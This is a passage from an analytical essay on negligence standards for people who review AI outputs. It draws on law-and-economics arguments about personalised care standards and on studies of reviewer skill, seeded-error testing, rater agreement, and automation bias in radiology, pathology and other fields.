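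The paper distinguishes skill (how cheaply someone can take a precaution) from riskiness (how much danger they create at a given level of care). In its main example, an accident would do $100 of harm. For an average person, low care costs $6 and leaves a 22 per cent chance of an accident, medium care costs $16 and leaves a 10 per cent chance, and high care costs $26 and leaves a 2 per cent chance. Medium care is best because the care and expected harm together cost $26, compared with $28 for low or high care.

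Now suppose half the population is skilled and pays half the average cost for each level of care, while the other half is unskilled and pays 50% more than average. High care is then best for the skilled, at a total of $15, and low care is best for the unskilled, at $31. If courts set a separate standard for each group, the average total falls from $26 to $23.

The result reverses when people differ in riskiness. If care costs everyone the same but some people are three times as dangerous as others, the dangerous group should take high care and the safe group low care. The average again falls to $23.

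Inexperience tends to make people unskilled, which is a reason to require less care from them, but also risky, which is a reason to require more. Ben-Shahar and Porat discuss an objection from the legal scholar Charles Korsmo, who thinks that requiring less care from unskilled people leads to absurd results, such as letting unskilled drivers go faster than skilled ones. They reply that people should take less of the precautions they are bad at and more of others.

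This reply works better for reviewers than for drivers, because a reviewer can often escalate. The junior doctor doesn't need to spend an hour with a textbook if she can ask a neurologist. In the illustration, the total cost of a review is $52.19 if Chloe does it and $9.82 if Ana does. Chloe should therefore pass the output to Ana straight away if the handover costs less than about $42. Even if Ana's time cost $5 a minute instead of $1, the total cost of her review would be only about $33.

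Personal standards probably save less than Ben-Shahar and Porat's $3 because, as the two acknowledge, unskilled people like Chloe might break a common standard. If such people have to pay only for the extra harm they cause, low care costs them $9 plus $12 in damages, less than the $24 they would spend to meet the medium standard. The average total cost under the common standard is then $24.50, so half of the $3 is saved without any change in the law. The other half comes from requiring skilled people to take more care.

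Ben-Shahar and Porat explain why insurers would not encourage the right level of care for each person, even though they already track how some customers drive and adjust their premiums. Premiums depend on expected payouts, and an insurer pays only when a court finds that its customer fell below the common standard. It therefore has no reason to reward a neurologist for catching errors that a competent doctor could miss. It also has no reason to encourage a weak reviewer to do less than the law requires, because it would have to pay the resulting claims. Insurers may still want customers to exceed the standard slightly because, as Shavell notes, this makes it less likely that a court will mistakenly find them negligent.

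### Who should do the work?

Negligence law influences how carefully people do something more than how often they do it. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) gives the example of drivers who take proper care and so pay nothing for the accidents that still happen. They will go for a drive on a whim even if the pleasure is worth less than the danger to pedestrians. Similarly, the price of an AI-written letter may not include the harm from errors that a careful reviewer misses, so clinics may produce too many letters. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* adds that the Hand formula does not reliably control how risky a method people choose. A clinic's decision to have an AI write its letters might be one such choice.

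Personal standards based on skill would probably make the first problem worse. In Ben-Shahar and Porat's example, an unskilled person who moves from medium to low care leaves victims with $22 of expected harm instead of $10, and she pays for none of it. A skilled person who moves from medium to high care leaves them with $2 instead of $10, but this $8 reduction does not make up for the $12 increase. Patients would also find it harder to protect themselves, since they could not tell whether their reviewer left a 2 or a 22 per cent risk. Standards based on riskiness have the opposite effect, because they require the most dangerous people to take the most care.

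The legal scholar Warren Schwartz made a related argument for the common standard in *Objective and Subjective Standards of Negligence* (1989). As Ben-Shahar and Porat describe it, less able people must either meet the standard at great expense or break it and pay damages. Some will decide that the activity is not worth the expense and give it up, so nobody has to test their ability or ban them.

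Suppose Chloe is a freelancer who earns $40 for each output and bears the cost of her own time. Under a personal standard, she would have to spend 32 minutes reviewing each output but would pay nothing for the errors she missed. She would make about $8 per output, and the victims would bear $20 of expected harm. Under the 95 per cent standard, each output would cost her at least $47, even if she had to pay only for errors that a better reviewer would have caught. She would stop taking the work, while Ana could continue and make a good profit.

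This is clearly an improvement if Ana takes over Chloe's outputs. But while the roads become safer when a bad driver gives up driving, a bad reviewer who quits may leave nobody to check the outputs. If the clinic used them anyway, the total cost of each would rise from $52 to $100. Schwartz's argument therefore applies to reviewers only if someone better replaces them or the clinic stops using unchecked outputs. It also applies less directly to employees. If the clinic pays for its staff's mistakes, Chloe has no financial reason to leave, but the clinic has a reason to give her outputs to Ana.

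Ben-Shahar and Porat suggest a compromise in which each person must meet the common standard or her personal one, whichever is higher. Skilled people would have to do more, and unskilled people would still have to meet the common standard. American law already treats special skill in roughly this way.

The compromise does well on their own figures. If unskilled people break the common standard and pay for the extra harm, the average total cost is $23, the same as with fully personal standards. Victims are better off because the unskilled pay them $12 of the $22 in expected harm, and less able people still have a reason to leave.

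### The penalty for becoming skilled

But the compromise would give people less reason to become skilled, and fully personal standards would give them even less. In Ben-Shahar and Porat's example, a personal standard requires $9 of care from an unskilled person and $13 from a skilled one. Training would cut the total cost of an unskilled person's activity from $31 to $15, but she would have to spend $4 more on care each time and pay for the training. For the same reason, employers might even prefer unskilled staff.

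Under a common standard, someone who trains can meet the same requirement for $8 instead of $24, so she gets the whole $16 benefit of her new skill. Under the compromise, an unskilled person who falls short and pays would spend an estimated $21, and a skilled person who meets the higher standard would spend $13. Training would therefore save her $8, half of the $16 it saves society.

Schwartz thought that courts could solve the problem by considering how much a person should have spent on improving her ability. A doctor could then not use her lack of skill as a defense if she should have corrected it. But he did not expect courts to manage this in practice. Ben-Shahar and Porat agree that it would require a lot of information, because a court would have to decide how much training was worthwhile for each defendant.

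Ben-Shahar and Porat go too far when they write that standards based on skill destroy the incentive to improve. In the illustration with five reviewers, Chloe would owe 32 minutes under a personal standard. If she trained until she was as good as Ana, she would owe only eight and save $24 on each output. That is still a good reason to train, even though her training saves $42 overall and the rest of the benefit goes to people her mistakes would have harmed.

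The penalty for improving is worst for the least able. Ed owes no review at all, because his checking is not worth the time it takes. If he improved to Dev's level, he would owe 35 minutes on every output. But people also learn for better pay or out of pride in their work, and higher expectations do not make a neurologist regret her training.

The incentives are again different for riskiness. Under a common standard, a person who becomes less dangerous gains nothing, since she still has to spend $16 on medium care. Under a personal standard, she could move from high to low care and save $20, although her being less dangerous is worth only $12 to society. She might therefore spend too much on becoming safer.

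### What courts would need to know

The traditional objection to personal standards is the cost of information. Shavell explains that to set any standard of care, a court needs to know how much different levels of care cost and how well they work. With personal standards, it would have to find this out for each defendant. Miceli accepts the usual view that the expense would generally outweigh the benefit, and he admits that a perfect system of graduated liability would be no easier to design.

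Ben-Shahar and Porat propose sorting people into a few groups to reduce the cost. Drivers on the same road, for instance, might have speed limits of 15, 20 or 25 miles an hour, depending on their group. Courts could similarly set low, medium and high standards for reviewers, but they would then have many disputes about people near the boundaries.

People would also need to know their own standard before they act. Ben-Shahar and Porat think this would often be easier than working out what a reasonable person would do, because people know themselves better than they know the average. But Mayer (2022) argues in *Implementing Personalized Negligence Law* that people are unreliable judges of their own traits and of how those traits affect the care they owe. He proposes giving them ways to measure and correct what they do. Reviewers are likely to need this help, because they often never hear about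 the errors they miss. Ben-Shahar and Porat concede that new drivers may not know how good they are, and the same must be true of new reviewers.

The law also has impersonal standards that do not depend on the cost of information, and Steel gives an example from nuisance law. If barbecue smoke kills a neighbour's delicate orchids, the neighbour has no claim, because the law ignores the neighbour's unusual sensitivity even if the person with the barbecue knew about the orchids.

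But Steel also thinks equal treatment is a good argument for personal standards. A common standard is based on how burdensome a precaution is for an ordinary person, so it can demand more from some people than from others. If morality requires each of us to bear the same burden for other people's safety, the standard should reflect how burdensome a precaution is for each person. Equalising burdens is a different aim from minimising total cost. In the illustration, everyone bears the same burden if everyone spends fifteen minutes, but under that rule Chloe misses almost half of the errors.

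A court could avoid inquiring into ability by using strict liability, under which people pay for all the harm they cause, however careful they were. Miceli shows that each person would then choose her own best level of care without the court knowing anything about her. Ana would work for eight minutes and Chloe for 32. Strict liability would be harsh on an individual reviewer, who might do everything right and still owe $5,000 for one missed error. A clinic could bear it more easily because it could spread the cost over thousands of letters.

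If courts set personal standards, highly skilled reviewers accused of carelessness will have a reason to hide their ability. Ben-Shahar and Porat suggest that courts should assume everyone is highly skilled until they prove otherwise, which would give everyone except the most skilled a reason to provide evidence of their actual ability.

They assume that courts can tell whether the evidence is credible. That would be difficult with reviewers, because a reviewer can fake a low score on a test with seeded errors by ignoring some of the errors she sees, though she can't fake a high one. A test taken after the accident would therefore be weak evidence. The clinic's earlier records would be more reliable if the reviewer had a reason to do well at the time.

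## How much do reviewers differ, and can their ability be measured?

The five reviewers in the cost example were imaginary. Real professionals are harder to compare because they see different cases, and a doctor who misses a lot of disease may simply have sicker patients. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, addressed this problem in a study of how well radiologists spotted pneumonia. They used 4.7 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration, read by 3,199 radiologists between 1999 and 2015. The radiologists were not using AI, so the results show how much trained people differ without its influence.

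### Skill and threshold

An X-ray in these departments usually goes to whichever radiologist is on call, so patients who arrive at the same place, at the same time of day and in the same month get their radiologist more or less by chance. Economists call this quasi-random assignment. Chan and colleagues checked it with 77 facts about the patients and their X-ray requests, such as age, temperature and past illnesses. These facts strongly predicted whether a patient would be diagnosed with pneumonia, but hardly predicted whether the patient's radiologist diagnosed it often. The balance was not perfect, so the researchers repeated the main analysis at 44 of the 104 sites, where patients' ages were evenly spread among radiologists, and found a slightly stronger result.

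If chance assigns the patients, differences in results must come largely from the radiologists. A radiologist at the 10th percentile diagnosed pneumonia in 8.9 per cent of patients, and one at the 90th percentile in 12.3 per cent. Miss rates varied much more proportionally, from 0.2 per cent of patients to 1.8 per cent. The researchers counted a miss when a patient went home without a diagnosis and came back with pneumonia within ten days, adjusting for people who fell ill after the first visit.

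A radiologist's decision depends on her skill at telling sick patients from healthy ones and on her threshold, which is how suspicious an image must look before she diagnoses disease. The radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. Under quasi-random assignment of patients, this can happen only if the frequent diagnosers are less skilled. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases, because a lower threshold catches more real cases along with more false ones.

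Chan and colleagues then built a model in which each radiologist sees a blurred version of the patient's true condition. The correlation between what she sees and the truth averaged 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of skill to 0.93 at the 90th. If all radiologists had average skill, diagnosis rates would vary 39 per cent less and miss rates 78 per cent less. If they instead agreed on how bad a miss is, diagnosis rates would vary 29 per cent less, but miss rates would vary about as much.

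On average, the radiologists acted as if missing pneumonia were 6.7 times as bad as giving antibiotics to someone who did not have it. A radiologist who knows she is less skilled at reading the images should therefore treat more of the doubtful ones as pneumonia. If a hospital made her use the same threshold as her best colleague, she would send more sick people home.

The researchers simulated several policies and compared each with a world in which nobody makes a mistake.

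| Policy | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | −0.2% |
| A threshold suited to each radiologist's skill | 0.4% |
| Raise everyone below the 25th percentile of skill to that level | 5.9% |
| Raise everyone below the median to the median | 14.4% |
| Raise everyone below the 75th percentile to that level | 26.5% |
| Combine the readings of two radiologists | 34.8% |

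The first two figures are too close to zero to tell apart, so a personal threshold was hardly better than a common one. Raising skill helped far more than either threshold. The figure for two radiologists is an upper limit because it assumes their mistakes are independent. None of the figures includes the cost of training or of a second reading.

The more skilled radiologists tended to be older, to specialise more in chest X-rays and to spend longer on each report, while the rank of their medical school made little difference. Some of what looks like ability may therefore be effort, so an individual standard that excused every radiologist with poor results would probably excuse a few who were rushing.

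### Who gains from AI help?

AI might narrow these differences if it helped the weakest reviewers most. A 2026 review, *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, reports that AI generally improves fracture detection most among trainees and other non-specialists. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, a small 2026 test, the average score of three less experienced clinicians rose from 0.735 to 0.818 with AI help, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

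Comparisons like these often depend on very few people. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, an October 2026 review of research on lung nodules, reports gains of 17.4 per cent for junior readers and 11 per cent for senior ones. It cautions against comparing the two figures because only one study measured senior readers and definitions of "junior" varied between studies.

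Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, studied a much larger sample of 227 radiologists, who had read chest X-rays with and without AI in an earlier experiment. AI raised their average accuracy by only 0.52 percentage points, from 90.09 to 90.61 per cent. Radiologists who were less accurate without AI gained more, as did those whose confidence better matched their accuracy. With the other factor held equal, radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate without AI gained 0.69 points less, and those whose confidence was one standard deviation better matched gained 0.49 points more.

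A likely explanation is that people who know when they might be wrong also know when to take advice. The individual prudent-person standard relies on the same ability, because it requires a reviewer to recognise the limits of her competence.

In a less encouraging earlier analysis of 140 radiologists from the same data, Yu, Moehring and colleagues found that AI made some radiologists better and others worse (*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, 2024). Neither years of experience, specialist training nor familiarity with AI predicted which radiologists would improve.

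Yu and colleagues also explain why weaker people can seem to gain more from AI than they do. Suppose a radiologist has a bad day and misreads several X-rays without AI. She will probably do better on the same images next time even if AI doesn't help her, so if she uses AI that time, she will look like a weak reader whom AI has improved. To avoid this, the researchers measured unaided skill on one set of cases and the gain from AI on another. The clear link between weakness and gain then disappeared. Martin took a similar precaution and still found a link, but it was not statistically significant among the 140 radiologists on a list supplied by the earlier team.

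Reactions to bad advice vary even more. In *Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment, 28 per cent of radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, and another 28 per cent rejected all the wrong advice. A deployer therefore has to test how well a reviewer checks AI outputs, because it cannot tell this from her CV or even from her record of working alone.

### Sensitivity and false alarms

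The simplest test is to count how many deliberately planted errors a reviewer catches, but a reviewer who rejected every output would score 100 per cent. Signal detection theory deals with this by also counting how many sound outputs the reviewer rejects. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the possible results for airport security. The officer can stop a dangerous bag (a hit) or let it through (a miss), and can stop a harmless bag (a false alarm) or correctly let it through.

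The usual measure of sensitivity, written d′, is z(H) − z(F), where H is the detection rate and F is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer queries. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

Suppose Farah catches 90 per cent of faulty letters but queries 40 per cent of the sound ones, so her sensitivity is about 1.5. George catches only 80 per cent of faulty letters but queries just 5 per cent of the sound ones, so his sensitivity is about 2.5. If the clinic requires a detection rate of 90 per cent, Farah passes and George fails, although George is much better at telling sound letters from faulty ones. He could catch 90 per cent by lowering his threshold, and would then query only about 11 per cent of the sound letters.

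George needs to be told to be more suspicious, whereas Farah needs training. Under an individual standard, George's misses are also harder to excuse than those of someone with low sensitivity, because he could have avoided half of them by querying more of the letters he had doubts about.

### Fictional bombs

Many airports use seeded errors every day to test their security screeners. Software inserts stored images of bombs, guns and knives into X-rays of passengers' bags, records whether the screener presses the alarm, and then shows whether the threat was fictional. Screeners in the European Union who score below a certain level must take extra training. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these fictional threats, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years.

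The researchers wanted to know how many fictional threats a screener must see before her score reflects her ability more than her luck. They used reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but testing experts recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when the result has consequences for the person. On average, it took 125 threats per screener to reach 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. The average screener saw 345 in half a year.

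The test became worse at distinguishing between screeners as their scores rose. Screeners caught more of the threats each year, perhaps because they had improved or because they had come to recognise the images, and their scores bunched near the top. In the last six months, measuring ability with a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 threats per screener, more than anyone saw.

Screeners' scores on fictional threats predicted how well they caught real ones. In 1,184 covert tests, people working for the airport tried to get prohibited items past the X-ray machine, and screeners caught 79 per cent of the items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 per cent better odds of catching the real item. But screeners did better on the fictional threats than on the real ones, so a score of 90 per cent does not mean that someone catches 90 per cent of real weapons.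 Some fictional threats are too easy to spot. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that 24 per cent of the projected images contained visible artifacts.

Buser and colleagues could not separate sensitivity from threshold. The airport's records mixed false alarms with bags that screeners had rejected for other reasons, such as too much liquid, so a screener with a high score might have been better at spotting threats or just readier to reject bags. Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. People are more likely to overlook things that rarely appear, and airports plant threats partly to keep screeners alert. A reviewer who gets a seeded error in every tenth letter may therefore do better than she would if errors were rare.

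British breast screening uses a separate exam instead. According to *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, everyone who reads screening mammograms in the UK must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that issues sets of 60 cases twice a year. The sets mix difficult cancers with healthy breasts, so they reveal false alarms too. Chen, in *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2016*, reported that 59 new readers recalled 73 per cent of the women who needed more tests, compared with 86 per cent for 726 experienced readers of the same cases. Chen, James and colleagues, in *British Society of Breast Radiology* (2019), compared the test scores of 447 readers with their real screening records. Readers who found many cancers in practice scored higher than those who found few and also recalled many healthy women.

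### How many seeded errors are enough?

Airport screeners look at each bag for a few seconds, so they soon see hundreds of the fictional threats used to test them. The ability of someone who reviews clinic letters or legal drafts is much harder to measure.

Suppose a clinic requires a detection rate of 90 per cent and wants to find out whether a reviewer who really catches 80 per cent falls short. It uses a two-sided 5 per cent test, so a reviewer who is exactly at the benchmark has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to be above or below it. It also wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of noticing the weaker reviewer's shortfall. The number of seeded errors it needs is

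n = [(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 86.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 per cent and 80 per cent that the clinic chose. The square roots reflect how much luck affects a reviewer's score at each level, and 0.9 − 0.8 is the difference the clinic wants to detect.

If the clinic plants 2 seeded errors in every 100 outputs, the reviewer must check 4,300 outputs to encounter 86 of them. At 15 minutes each, that takes 1,075 hours, or more than six months of full-time work. Even then, the clinic would fail to identify one in five of the reviewers who catch only 80 per cent of errors. Detecting reviewers who catch 85 per cent would take 316 seeded errors and about two years.

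The clinic could speed this up by seeding errors. At 10 seeded errors per 100 outputs, it would need only 215 hours, but the reviewer would spend a tenth of her time on fakes and probably start looking out for them. An exam with 86 faulty letters and 86 sound ones would take 43 hours, though people try harder in exams. Raters who compare short answers are easier to test, because at one minute per comparison a rater would get through 4,300 in about 72 hours.

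All these figures combine different types of error. To measure separately how well a reviewer catches wrong doses and dangerous drug interactions, the clinic needs 86 seeded errors of each type. A whole team's average is much easier to measure. If 43 reviewers each check 100 letters, which takes each of them 25 hours, together they will see 86 seeded errors.

This is a serious problem for an individual standard. Even to sort reviewers into a few groups, as Ben-Shahar and Porat suggest, a clinic might need half a year of records to place one reviewer correctly, and she may have improved by then. Without such records, a court would be guessing, much like the four judges in *Imbree* who tried to separate inexperience from carelessness. Under an objective standard, the court does not need the reviewer's detection rate, because it asks whether a competent reviewer would have caught the fault.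 But a clinic that sets a common pass mark still has to measure each reviewer against it.

### Measuring accuracy without an answer key

Planted errors can test reviewers only when someone knows the right answers. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate each rater's accuracy without knowing the right answers, using the pattern of agreement among several people who rated the same outputs.

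In a simple case, raters A, B and C mark outputs as sound or faulty. Assume that each does better than chance, is equally accurate on sound and faulty outputs, and makes mistakes independently of the others. Two raters with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens at a rate of pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Doubling this rate and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Suppose A and B agree on 74 per cent of outputs, A and C on 66 per cent, and B and C on 62 per cent. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If p is rater A's accuracy, (2p − 1)² is 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24, or 0.64, so she is right 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation, which doesn't require knowing any of the right answers, gives 80 per cent for B and 70 per cent for C.

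The full Dawid-Skene method estimates how often each rater gives each label for each true answer, so it can distinguish a rater who misses faults from one who reports faults that aren't there. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that the method first estimates the probable answer for each output, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable. It then uses those answers to re-estimate each rater's reliability, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

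Estimating raters' accuracy from how often they agree takes more than two raters in the simple case, because one agreement rate cannot determine two accuracies. When *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied this method to two AI classifiers that labelled comments in software, it used 400 human answers as a starting point.

The main weakness of the Dawid-Skene method is its assumption that reviewers make mistakes independently. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests AI tools that check citations, three AI raters judged whether references were real or invented. The majority was right about 97.5 per cent of 80 invented references but only 33 per cent of 52 real ones. The raters shared a tendency to call real papers fake, and a method based on agreement would tend to count that as accuracy. The same could happen with people. If three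 junior doctors regularly approve letters containing a drug interaction that none of them has heard of, and a pharmacist objects each time, the method would probably lower the pharmacist's estimated accuracy.

### When experts disagree

A fixed benchmark also requires experts to agree on what counts as a mistake. They can agree that a letter names the wrong drug, but many AI outputs call for more judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied one such task, deciding which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Ten safety researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals, with four scoring each. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

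Before the discussions, researchers agreed with colleagues about which proposal was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent when Baig and colleagues used the revised scores and kept only judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident. For the final set of 92 pairs, they also required a score gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. Even on these clearer cases, they estimate that other experts would match the chosen answer 77 per cent of the time. The estimate is rough because it combines scores from different people, and Baig and colleagues think it is slightly too low.

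If a company used these answers to test its reviewers and required a score of 90 per cent, a typical expert would fail, though not necessarily because she was careless or unskilled. Some disagreements came from mistakes, such as the 17 per cent in which one researcher had misread the proposal. But in 23 per cent the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, and in 21 per cent they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently.

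*TASTE* is a small study of an unusually speculative task, but *InsightPro* (2026) describes a similar problem with research ideas in 12 fields. Three experts scored 72 ideas, and the average correlation between their scores was only 0.57. They agreed least on whether an idea was sound, which is probably what a company would most want a reviewer to judge.

People agree much more easily once they know how things turned out. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), reviewers compared pairs of options from long AI tasks and then learned the outcomes. Of the 172 clear preferences they gave afterwards, 170 matched the official answer. Outcomes are therefore a good source of answers for a test, but courts should be cautious because they always know that the output caused harm. A fault that looks obvious at trial may have divided experts when the reviewer approved the output.

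A deployer could mark reviewers' work more fairly by adapting the *Bolam* test for doctors, so that approving an output counts as missing a fault only if no responsible expert would have approved it. Few reviewers could object to this test, but a good score would be little evidence of how well they handle outputs on which experts disagree.

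## What can be expected when the AI misleads or outperforms its reviewers?

A pharmacist who reads a prescription on her own may notice that the dose is too high, but she may let the same dose through if an AI system has already marked it as safe. Because of this automation bias, a reviewer can perform worse with the AI than without it. A court deciding what a competent reviewer would have caught could therefore reach a different answer depending on whether it assumes she saw the AI's assessment first.

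The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two reasons why people follow wrong advice from machines. They may overlook signs of an error, or they may believe that the machine's judgement is better than their own. Overlooking signs is often careless, but deferring can be reasonable because the machine's judgement often is better. A reviewer who defers may also be concentrating hard.

Also, when a machine is almost always right, the person watching it has little to do and gradually stops noticing problems. Psychologists call this vigilance decrement. Htin gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021. The system that controlled engine power malfunctioned, and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they could not recover from the dive. Htin gives the same explanation for the behaviour of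 Uber's safety driver, who was streaming a television show. He thinks the law cannot expect people to step in at the moment a system fails, because that is when they are least ready.

This seems too generous to the driver. Attention drifts involuntarily, but the driver chose to put on a television show. A prudent person who knows her attention fades would take breaks or ask to swap tasks, if her employer allows it. A reviewer who approves letters one at a time is more active than a pilot using autopilot, but if 49 letters in 50 are sound, her work is not very different.

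### How often does wrong advice win?

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult diagnoses from ChatGPT-4o, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, while those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases would have fallen by about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of the doctors used it.

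Every doctor in the trial had the 20 hours of training, so the results show that it was not enough to protect them, but not whether it helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from doctors who were not misled but would have missed the diagnosis without good advice.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then again two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their results overall, but wrong advice overturned correct first judgements at a rate of about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

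More experienced experts relied less on the AI, as did those who had been confident working alone, but those who felt confident while using the AI relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence after reading an AI output is therefore a poor sign that she has checked it properly.

Experience partly protects reviewers from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82.3 per cent. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8 and 45.5 per cent. A hospital that tested its radiologists only with correct suggestions would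 have missed most of this difference.

An experiment in China in 2023 found a similar pattern on a larger set of images. Forty clinicians looked for a torn ligament in 200 knee scans, once with AI help and once without. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. With its help, they corrected 833 diagnoses but got 132 wrong that they had got right on their own. These 132 made up 45.5 per cent of the 290 mistakes they made with AI help. The AI misled specialists 1.6 times each on average, and clinicians without specialist training 4.5 times.

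All the clinicians the researchers interviewed denied that the AI had misled them. *Beyond Automation* explains that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to let their overseers stay alert to automation bias, but this is hard for overseers who think the bias affects only other people.

However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that did find the bias used online workers with no stake in the result, who were asked, for example, to guess whether a criminal would reoffend. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9 per cent of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

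The mammogram experiment casts some doubt on the survey's explanation, because its radiologists were misled on a familiar task. But the product was fictional and had a high error rate, so the experiment is better evidence of how badly people can be misled than of how often it happens in a hospital. Deployers would still be wrong to assume that their own experts can't be misled.

### Errors people can see and errors they cannot

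Reviewers also catch some types of error much more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, paid 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them by hand, with several kinds of error. Workers caught 82 per cent of the wrong digits and about 77 per cent of the figures copied from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to understand what should count as a company's emissions, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

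A 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference to accuracy. The bonus may have been too small, but Beck and colleagues think the workers may already have been doing their best. If so, an honest-best-effort standard would excuse nearly all of them for missing seven in ten of the conceptual errors. Workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate because they let fewer errors through, though they also rejected more correct figures.

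Experts also have trouble reviewing AI outputs when the work calls for judgement. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and queried 10 per cent of the correct assessments. This gives a sensitivity of about 1.1, lower than the 1.5 of Farah, the imaginary reviewer who needed more training.

People might learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out that its advice is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer hard questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the AI 67 per cent of the time if it was always right and 21 per cent if it was always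 wrong. Without this feedback, they followed the always-right AI 38 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 48 per cent.

Most reviewers get little feedback of this kind. Seeded errors can provide some, but only for faults that somebody already knows how to recognise.

### When no available reviewer can judge the output

In all these experiments, somebody knew the right answer, which will be less common as AI systems come to outperform the people who check them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors were tested on a set of cases. Doctors with access to an AI scored 76 per cent, and those without it scored 74 per cent. The AI alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access would have done better on average by copying its answers. Models have improved a great deal since then.

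Suppose an AI system examines heart scans and predicts which patients will have a heart attack within a year. It is right more often than any cardiologist, but people can't see the pattern it relies on. A cardiologist must approve each prediction before the patient starts a drug with serious side effects. She looks carefully at one patient's scan, sees nothing unusual and approves the prediction. The prediction is wrong, and the drug damages the patient's liver.

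An honest-best-effort standard would excuse her and every other cardiologist. It would also have excused her if she had rejected the prediction and the patient had died of a heart attack. It requires only that she carefully examine a scan that doesn't contain the information she needs.

A fixed benchmark works no better. If it requires reviewers to recognise wrong predictions, every cardiologist fails, even the best, so a finding of fault does not distinguish careful doctors from careless ones. If the benchmark is instead what competent cardiologists do, it may come to permit whatever is customary. Once most of them approve the predictions without scrutiny, the *Bolam* test would protect anyone who does the same. A court could still reject the custom under *Bolitho* if it had no logical basis, but the fact that the AI is right more often than cardiologists is a fairly good basis for it.

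Selbst predicted in 2020 that negligence law would struggle with AI errors that users cannot recognize. The law limits liability to foreseeable harm, partly because nobody can anticipate every consequence of their actions. AI tools are often useful because they find patterns too complex for people, so their users may be unable to tell an error from a success. Selbst therefore calls the harm from these errors "functionally unforeseeable" to users. AI might reduce the total number of injuries, but the people still injured would regularly lose in court. He doubts that judges will adapt as they did to earlier technologies, because companies keep their systems secret and the systems change quickly. He wants legislation that at least requires AI to be interpretable and transparent.

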